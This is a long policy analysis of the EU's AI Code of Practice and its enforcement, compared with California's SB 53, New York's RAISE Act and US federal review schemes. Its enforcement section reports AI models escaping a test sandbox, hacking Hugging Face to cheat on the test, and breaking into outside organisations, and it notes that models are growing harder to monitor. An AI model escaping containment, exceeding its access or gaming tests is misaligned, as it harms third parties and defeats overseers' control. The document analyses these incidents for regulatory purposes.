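The final code requires outside evaluation, although the Act does not expressly require it and, by one participant's account, companies resisted it. A signatory must normally bring in qualified outside evaluators before it releases a model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone suitable. After release, it must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication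 of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

Incident reporting also stayed in the code, but this is weaker evidence that the chairs resisted pressure. Article 55 already required it, so the companies could at most have made it less detailed.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI (2024)*, a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures, gives an independent idea of what a strong code would contain. The experts rated incident reporting and the sharing of security information as the most effective, with 70 to 91 per cent agreement depending on the type of risk. Outside audits before release also ranked near the top, with 62 to 87 per cent. The final code includes both these measures and audits, though the audit rules have exceptions that a determined company could exploit. The companies seem to have narrowed the code's scope and softened its copyright rules without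 removing its main safety checks.

### The safety chapter step by step

The chairs expected the safety chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories will often have to use methods that are at least "state of the art", meaning as good as the best available. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out systemic risk. The state-of-the-art standard lets the requirements rise as testing improves, but it leaves room for argument about which methods are best.

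Suppose a company is developing a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The company first needs a safety framework that sets out risk tiers based on what the model can do. One tier might cover a model that only repeats textbook knowledge, and the next a model that could guide a beginner through practical laboratory problems. The company must explain which safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when its models will reach a higher one. It must also give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework and review the framework at least once a year.

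The company then identifies the model's systemic risks. It must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others and write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm.

Next, the provider analyses each risk. It might compare how well people do on a relevant laboratory task with and without the model's help. It must also test the model in an open-ended way, because a fixed list of questions can miss abilities that nobody expected. It then uses this evidence to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a rating such as "moderate" instead of a number.

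The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the results with its tiers. It adds a safety margin because tests may miss some of what a model can do and users may find ways around safeguards. The tiers must be measurable for the four compulsory risks. For other risks, the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

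Safeguards might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers or giving access only to vetted users. They must withstand people who try to defeat them. The company must also protect the model from theft, unless a more capable model is already free to download, in which case a thief would gain little.

Before release, the company sends the AI Office a model report. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state what would make that justification fail, and describe how the company reached its decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it. The public gets much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

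Signatories must collect information relevant to serious incidents before any occur, because the records may be lost or scattered by the time a company learns of one. A first report is due within two days if a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Reporting is not an admission of fault. A company may have to reassess its framework after an incident or near miss, including a near miss with another company's similar model. The nuclear industry recognised the value of learning from other operators' near misses after the accident at Three Mile Island.

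The company decides how much risk is acceptable, which is the most important step in this process. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) warn in *Regulating AI Agents* that so much discretion could weaken the limits on AI systems that act on their own. They also find that the code requires extensive measures against misuse, which the Act itself barely covers. Some of the company's discretion is unavoidable because there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. This discretion makes the quality of the AI Office's review very important, since a company that sets its risk tiers too high could follow every step and still release a dangerous model.

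### Commitment 8: who is responsible for a risk

The code is also meant to keep a company from ignoring its own safety staff. Commitment 8 requires each signatory to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk and describe the arrangement in its framework. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of how to interpret this commitment, lists the four kinds.

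| Responsibility | What it could mean when a company wants to release a model |
|---|---|
| Risk ownership | The head of the team building the model must keep its risks acceptable |
| Support and monitoring | A chief risk officer helps that team and questions its test results |
| Assurance | Internal auditors check that both followed the framework |
| Oversight | A committee of the board supervises the others and can challenge the decision |

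The titles in the second column are examples, and a small company might organise itself differently. The roles are separated so that someone who wants to meet a launch date is not the only judge of whether the launch is safe. Separating them also makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else was checking, or for managers to ignore warnings as they did at Peach Bottom.

The people in these roles can achieve little without support, so signatories must give them suitable staff, money, information and computing resources. Corporate governance rules rarely require computing resources, but a risk team cannot test a large model without access to expensive chips. Signatories must also promote a "healthy risk culture", in which people approach risks in a reasoned and balanced way.

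The study appeared in October 2026, more than 15 months after the code. It focuses on the four responsibilities because they most needed clarification, compares them with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and offers companies a checklist. The AI Office can easily check that a company has filled the four roles, but it will be harder to tell whether a chief risk officer could actually stop a profitable launch, especially as the company's own employees or directors can hold all four.

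### Who signed and who refused

Twenty-six companies had signed by 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, as Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported. Anthropic also signed. Google signed despite its complaints about the drafting, and said it still worried that the Act and the code would slow AI in Europe. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025).

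Meta refused to sign the code. It had threatened to refuse in February, months before the final text existed, and in July it said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Henry Ford also refused to sign his industry's New Deal code, but he was bound by it anyway. The EU's code does not bind Meta, although the company still has to obey the AI Act.

xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the safety chapter. It called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on copyright and transparency. The Commission accepted this, so companies can in practice treat the code as three separate codes. A company may therefore reject one chapter without losing the benefits of the others, which weakens any bargain that depended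 on accepting the whole text.

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* at one stage listed 28 full signatories, but a later version lists 21. The later version omits eight little-known names, such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and adds AI Studio Delta. A company can withdraw at any time, but some of the eight may never have been model providers. None of the large developers left. The best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are on neither list.

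The AI Office now chairs a task force in which signatories discuss how to apply the code consistently. Signing thus brings regular contact with the regulator as well as less paperwork. This contact could matter more than the drafting did, because many of the code's requirements depend on words such as "appropriate" and "adequate".

The Commission has used the same method for a second code, on labelling AI-generated content. Independent experts drafted it, and about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). About half of them are small or recently founded. One part of the code covers how AI companies mark their systems' output, and the other covers how organisations using those systems label deepfakes and some texts. Meta signed the part for AI companies, so its refusal in 2025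 did not mean it rejected EU codes in general.

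## How the EU's AI code is being enforced

The EU AI Code had no penalties behind it for its first year. The AI Act's duties applied from August 2025, but the European Commission could not penalise developers for breaching them until 2 August 2026. By early December, the Commission's AI Office had questioned more than 30 companies but had not fined anyone. It had reportedly prepared to investigate two of the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

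### From a question to a fine

| Power | What the AI Office or the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| Information requests (Article 91) | Demand technical documents, model reports and other evidence |
| Evaluations (Article 92) | Test a model, or appoint independent experts to test it, with access to the source code if necessary |
| Corrective orders (Article 93) | Tell a provider to meet its duties or reduce a risk |
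| Market restrictions (Article 93) | Make a provider limit, withdraw or recall a model |
| Fines (Article 101) | Charge up to 3 per cent of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the first three articles form a sequence of increasingly severe steps, all backed by fines. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 3 per cent fine would be more than €9 billion.

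Under Article 92, as ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, the Office must consult the AI Board before testing a model. It also needs a reason, such as inadequate answers to an information request or a warning about systemic risk from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts.

The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Christoph puts the maximum fine for ignoring an information request or refusing access to a model at 1 per cent of turnover. But *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, as published on ai-act-law.eu, sets the same 3 per cent limit for these failures as for breaking the Act's main rules.

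The AI Act does not list breaking the code as an offence. A signatory that skipped one of the code's steps could still argue that it had met the Act's requirements in another way. Under the 1933 Act, by contrast, the prosecution only had to prove that a firm had broken its code.

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice. It keeps its formal powers for cases that these talks do not resolve. Even then, a developer can offer commitments on a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This could fix a problem much sooner than years of litigation would, though other developers would learn less about what the law requires. The NRA also closed most valid complaints with a promise to comply, but those promises had little force.

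*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) describes three channels through which people outside the Commission can report violations. The Whistleblower Tool is for people who work with AI providers, another channel is for companies that build products on somebody else's model, and a general Complaint Tool is open to anyone. The Complaint Tool covers AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a finished chatbot, but not the models underneath them. Reports about a skipped safety test will therefore have to come mainly from staff. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission can also interview a company's employees during an investigation.

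### The first questions

Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. He found the Office very cooperative before August, but in the requests it assumed that companies had used the year to prepare their documents and either sign the code or comply in some other way. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

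Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received the requests. Some reports date the requests to 29 August, which therefore cannot be right. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, published that weekend. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September without naming the companies. Its spokesman said the requests mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

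By then the Office had a much more urgent problem. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they did this to cheat on the test they were taking. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

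Both companies gave the Office documents voluntarily. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Office had judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

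On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

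The planned investigations face a legal obstacle. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Several lawyers argue that both companies' models were being tested when they broke out, and that the Act therefore does not apply to what happened.

The people who described the investigations to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This does not fully answer the objection, because the Act does not require a company to assess risks when the Act does not apply.

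The Commission would have a stronger case if a company was already selling the model or using it in its own work. Stan identifies one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship, Sol. Testing a model that customers can already use is not testing "before" release in any ordinary sense. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), written before the incidents, argues that using an AI system inside the company that made it could be enough to bring the system under the Act. On this view, the exemption ends when employees start to rely on the system, even if the public has never seen it. But the paper concedes that it is unclear which activities before deployment the exemption covers.

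The Act and the code require developers to look for dangerous abilities, and the obvious time to do so is before release. If the exemption covers everything done before release, the Office can demand the results of a dangerous test but cannot require the company to run it safely. Legislators probably wanted to leave researchers alone because they assumed that a laboratory test harms nobody outside the laboratory, an assumption that proved wrong in July. Whatever the courts decide, the Office can still ask how companies secure and monitor the models they already sell, and answers about a failed test may be relevant.

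### Thirty-six people

Just before enforcement began, the unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 staff, according to Stan. Agence Europe had earlier reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. At the end of July the Commission announced 38 more staff for the Office, but in late September the New York Times still put the safety unit at about 40. Most of the new staff had presumably not started yet or were assigned to other work, since the Office also enforces rules on chatbots, deepfakes and banned uses of AI.

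The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, more than four times the July figure. According to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), eight think tanks asked the Commission for the same number in an open letter. The Czech site expects officials to act mostly on complaints, rather than check every provider, until the team grows. This is plausible for small providers but less so for the few companies with the riskiest models, which the Office can hardly overlook.

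The unit's expertise matters as much as its size. Developers compete with the Office for the same specialists, and the Office can hire outside evaluators only if enough of them exist. Hungary has proposed a more ambitious solution, placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories. American nuclear plants already have resident government inspectors, who are useful, though at Peach Bottom hired engineers rather than the inspectors exposed the sleeping operators. Inspectors in AI laboratories would have a harder job, because they would need to understand the work well enough to recognise a bad decision.

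Politicians have complained that the Office moves too slowly. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, objected that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese outlet Yicai. Axel Voss, a German MEP from the same party as the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

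The complaint about speed is only partly fair. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened its first case within months of the main duties taking effect, but none of the early cases produced a fine in the first year. Four months of questions about AI models is an ordinary pace for the Commission. But developers may release several new models before the Commission finishes investigating an old one, and the commitments procedure may be the only tool fast enough to keep up.

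### Whether signatories do what they signed

Outsiders have little evidence on this question, because providers submit the most informative documents, their full safety frameworks and model reports, to the AI Office in confidence. The Commission says that most providers of the most advanced models have signed the code and "are implementing" it, but this is a general assurance, not a finding about any one company.

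Researchers have therefore worked from what companies publish. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compared the safety measures in the code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies, including frameworks and model cards (the reports that accompany a new model). The comparison helps identify measures that companies had already adopted or promised voluntarily, but it cannot show whether they followed the final code, which did not yet exist.

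*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) went further and graded 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria, covering how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. The frameworks scored poorly. Many commitments were so vague that a reader could not predict what the company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. The criteria drew on older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, not on the code, and a low score is not a breach. But vagueness is a serious fault in a document that regulators are supposed to enforce, because almost any safeguard would satisfy a promise of "appropriate" safeguards at a certain level of danger.

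The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives similar reasons for the lack of outside checks. Most frameworks are recent, companies publish little about how they apply them, and auditors have no common standard. Most frameworks also lack numerical risk limits like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

The code's requirement for outside evaluation should eventually produce better evidence, but it applies only if a company can find a qualified evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that there may not be enough of them, and that developers have considerable influence over the terms of an evaluation. An evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to soften bad news. The code protects evaluators against retaliation, but a company may still be able to avoid a critic by choosing someone else next time.

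Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, makes the more basic objection that developers partly decide for themselves what "safe" means, which test is conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody makes them disclose these decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public list of such choices, on which each company would state what it had decided. The list would cost the Office very little, make companies easier to compare and make careless choices harder to hide, though it would not make those choices unlawful.

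Pour Demain and two other groups raised the same problem in an open letter to EU leaders in November. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The signers wanted the EU to be able to check claims about test results and the computing power used in training, and to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines.

The Hugging Face breach may yet directly test OpenAI's adherence to the code, which requires a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. If officials learned of the incident from a blog post, OpenAI had not reported it by then. That would not prove a violation, because the deadline may not have passed or the research exemption may have applied.

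### What the tests can measure

Even an honest company might be unable to show that its model is safe. Developers often test models with benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks that let them compare results. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the risks in the EU's rules. The questions concentrated on a few undesirable habits, and none tested the abilities most relevant to loss of human control, such as those a model would need to act on its own against its developer's wishes. The study concluded that public benchmarks alone could not provide the evidence the code requires.

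Coverage has since improved. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) sorts 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks under the code's four compulsory risks, including loss of control, and reports results for 18 models. It presents each item in its original form, then reworded with the same meaning, and finally as part of a longer task in which the model acts as an agent. These variations can reveal whether a model refuses a dangerous request only when the wording is familiar. Still, 1,188 items are a small sample for four such broad risks.

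*Position* (2026) argues that behavioural tests can find that a model does something dangerous but cannot establish that it never will. Asking more questions would not remove this limit. The paper compares 21 laws and codes with what testers can verify in practice. It puts Article 55 in its worst category and the EU AI Code in the middle one, though its assessment of the code relies on secondary sources.

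These studies are a stronger argument against relying on benchmarks than against the code, which also requires open-ended testing and outside evaluators. They do mean the Office should be suspicious of a model report whose case for safety rests on high benchmark scores. In the July incidents, for example, the models revealed a dangerous ability by breaking out of a test rather than by answering its questions.

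### Signing has not been a shield

The Commission promised signatories more trust and told companies that stayed out to expect more questions. But the only two companies publicly facing investigation so far are signatories. Meta refused to sign. Borak lists it with OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose models were involved in hacking incidents, but the reports of planned investigations do not mention Meta. It may have received one of the August requests and may face an investigation later.

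The two cases should reassure anyone who feared that signing the code would give developers immunity, but they also weaken the incentive to sign. To preserve that incentive, the Commission could ask signatories fewer routine questions, as it promised, while treating serious incidents the same way whoever caused them. Comparing the August questionnaires would show whether it has done so, but they are confidential.

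### The 1934 condition applied to AI

A firm obeys a code if it expects to lose more from being caught than it would gain by cheating. This condition explained why firms stopped obeying the New Deal codes, and it also applies to AI developers.

| Part of the condition | In 1934 | For an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of reputation | Customers who looked for the Blue Eagle | Business customers' confidence and the Commission's trust |
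| Punishment | A fine of up to $500 a day, or prison | A fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover, or loss of the European market |
| Chance of detection | Complaints from workers, customers and rivals | Whistleblowers, outside evaluators, the Office's questions and public incidents |
| Profit from cheating | Undercutting rivals that kept to the code | Releasing a model while rivals are still testing theirs |
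| Cost of complying | Mainly higher wages | Tests, security, specialist staff and delay |

Suppose a developer had a turnover of €20 billion last year, so its maximum fine is €600 million. It could skip an outside evaluation and release a model a month early, which would earn it an extra €100 million and save €10 million in costs. It thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the public will find out, which would cost it €500 million in business, so its expected loss is €50 million. The expected fine therefore has to be €60 million to cancel out the rest of the gain. A 10 per cent chance of the maximum fine would be enough. If the company expects a fine of only a fifth of the maximum, the chance has to be 50 per cent.

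The size of the maximum fine thus matters less than whether developers believe the Commission would impose something close to it. Growth also weakens the penalty, because the limit is based on the previous year's turnover. A company whose sales have since tripled faces a maximum of 1 per cent of its current sales. Losing access to European customers is probably the greater threat to such a company, but it is also the one officials would be most reluctant to carry out.

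The AI Office's one large advantage over the NRA is that it has more staff per company. The NRA's Compliance Division had roughly one employee for every 2,000 firms. The code's safety chapter applies to perhaps 5 to 15 companies, so even a unit of 36 has at least two people for each. The Office can question each company regularly, which the NRA tried to do with shoe factories only in its last months.

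Violations of the EU's AI code are harder to detect than the low wages and cut prices that violated New Deal codes. Very few people know whether a developer set its risk tiers too high or ended a test too soon, and most of them work for the developer. The Whistleblower Tool may therefore help uncover more violations than several extra officials would.

Developers will also learn faster than the firms of 1934, which needed months to discover how rarely the government punished anyone. Every frontier developer will study the OpenAI and Anthropic cases closely. If the Commission drops the cases because of the research exemption, other developers may conclude that they can't be punished for anything they do before release. A heavy fine could do almost as much harm, because both companies disclosed their incidents publicly and other developers may respond by disclosing less. The Commission can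 avoid this by lowering fines for companies that disclose promptly and reserving the highest fines for those that conceal what happened.

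## American rules that rest on developers' own safety frameworks

American law gives AI developers more freedom than the EU's code does. California and New York require the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but neither state limits how dangerous a model may be. The federal government has no comparable law. Since August 2026 it has relied on an agreement under which developers let officials examine new models early. It calls the agreement voluntary and has not published it.

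### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the White House secured eight commitments from seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They agreed, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The commitments carried no penalties, and the White House set up no system for checking them.

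Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry association, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17 and 22.9 per cent, but the scores it reports for individual companies fit the lower one. Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images,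 largely because half of them made no models that generate either and so passed automatically.

A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons for not disclosing how it protects its model weights. But rewards for reporting flaws work only if outsiders know about them, and the average score there was still only 34 per cent. The study also cannot show how much the promises changed companies' behaviour. Every company described what its model could do, for example, which is good safety practice, but companies might have done so anyway to advertise their models.

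At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Each framework would state what level of risk the company considered intolerable, and the company would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The 12 frameworks to which Stelling and colleagues gave low grades followed from this promise. Still, the Seoul promise was much easier to turn into law than the White House commitments, because a legislature could require companies to publish a framework and a court could read it, even if it was vague.

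### The stricter bill that California's governor vetoed

California's legislature first tried to impose safety duties directly. SB 1047, which it passed in 2024, covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to set up a safety programme before training began, assess the risks and be able to shut a model down completely. A new state board would have supervised the scheme.

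Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the ones it covered. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a student note in the *Washington University Law Review*, describes another weakness. The bill covered a model only if it met both the computing and cost thresholds, and computing was getting cheaper. By one projection, a model that met the computing threshold would cost about $155 million to train in 2024 and $31 million by 2029. The final bill let officials change the computing threshold but not lower the cost threshold, so it would have exempted increasingly powerful models over time.

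The note adds that developers who assess and report their own risks may comply only superficially. This criticism applies even more strongly to SB 53, the law California eventually passed, because it relies mainly on disclosure. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Newsom convened a working group after the veto to propose a different approach. He signed the resulting bill on 29 September 2025. It dropped the vetoed bill's supervisory board and its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

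### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) notes that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was not consistent enough to protect the public. The law therefore made the industry's own practice compulsory. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which now includes any later training that modifies the model, and replaced the cost test with one based on company size. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, have the most duties.

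These large developers must publish a framework that covers ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the developer will apply, its use of outside assessors, its protection of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from help with weapons of mass destruction, from a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful supervision, or from a model that escapes control.

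By the day it releases a new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months, but these summaries are not made public. The law therefore covers both internal use and the period before release, while lawyers still dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers them.

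A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model count only if somebody is hurt. The July 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models injured nobody, so they would qualify only if the models had used deception to get around their developers' controls and this had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The law also excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. The EU's code, by contrast, lists serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable whether or not anyone is injured.

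SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger or a violation. An earlier version of the bill would have protected contractors too.

### Why a framework can promise little

SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to each topic, but it sets no minimum standard for any of them, and no official has to approve the framework. A developer could probably satisfy the requirement about outside assessors by explaining that it uses them only occasionally.

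The penalties may encourage vagueness, because a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine. Suppose one company promises not to release any model that completes more than 20 per cent of a set of dangerous laboratory tasks. If it releases a model that completes 25 per cent, the violation is easy to prove. A rival that promised only "appropriate" safeguards could release the same model with little legal risk.

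A company can also weaken its framework later without permission, though it must publish any materially changed version and a justification within 30 days. It could relax a threshold, release a model under the new one and explain the change afterwards. Its summary of the risk assessments would still be due by the release date, so an attentive reader might notice. Journalists, employees and rivals can compare the two versions, and a company with business customers may be embarrassed to explain why it lowered a safety standard. This scrutiny restrains companies, but it depends on outsiders understanding what changed, and the law lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish.

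Under SB 53, dishonesty is riskier for a developer than a weak promise. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and about a large developer's compliance with its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state can therefore act against a company that claims to have run a test it skipped.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and 0.005 per cent for one with revenue of $20 billion, whereas the EU can fine a company up to 3 per cent. Fines for several violations could add up to more, but a fine this small would hardly affect a decision about an important release. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature.

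Amendments also removed SB 53's requirement for annual outside audits starting in 2030, the provision that would have done most to test whether companies kept their promises. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the 2030 date would give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law requires a developer only to describe how it uses third parties.

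### New York's version and the threat of federal pre-emption

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The December version required annual independent audits, according to the firm's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul had already agreed with legislators to rewrite the act, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. The two states now require identical frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

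Most of the remaining differences make New York's law stricter. The table draws on *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
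| Power to add reporting duties | The legislature | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| Statement of ownership | None | Required from large developers every two years |

New York's new office may matter more than the higher fines. It can require developers to report or publish more without a new law, so it could fill some gaps in their frameworks. It still could not rely on ordinary citizens to bring cases. In both states the attorney general enforces the main duties, though New York's office can also fine a developer $1,000 a day over its ownership statement.

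New York cannot enforce its law before January 2027. California exempts incident reports and employees' complaints from public-records requests, so outsiders have little official evidence of how well developers comply. From January 2027, California must publish anonymised annual summaries of both.

Federal law could override both states' laws. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says a December 2025 executive order was meant to protect AI companies from "varying State laws". An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the main threat to these laws is a federal statute. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would set federal rules on transparency and testing for frontier models. An article in the legal publication Lawfare calls it the best federal proposal so far but criticises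 how much state law it would displace. The bill was still a discussion draft in July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Early access for the federal government

The federal government had already begun to examine some models under agreements that gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for publishing the results.

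On 2 June 2026 Donald Trump ordered a wider scheme, mainly because of Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had announced in April. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". The framework is therefore a co-written code, although outsiders cannot read it.

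Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom officials and the developer choose together. This limited release, which may come well before the public one, is meant to let organisations such as hospitals and power companies strengthen their defences first.

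Industry helped to shorten the period. Trump had planned to sign an earlier version in May but cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders. According to Lawfare, that draft had allowed 90 days, and critics feared a voluntary review could become a licensing system. The signed order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or approval before release.

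### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models and the limited release of GPT-5.6

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, presumably because it could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, and restored them on 1 July.

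The legal basis was doubtful. Export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that, under the department's interpretation, potential access to output a model has not yet produced does not count as an export. The government could in principle have put the models on a list of controlled items, but in 2025 Trump's officials had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created the category for model weights.

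On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It had planned to release the model to everyone. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the restriction "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

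### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026). He asks which models it covers, who may see the framework and whether developers can still share models with foreign governments.

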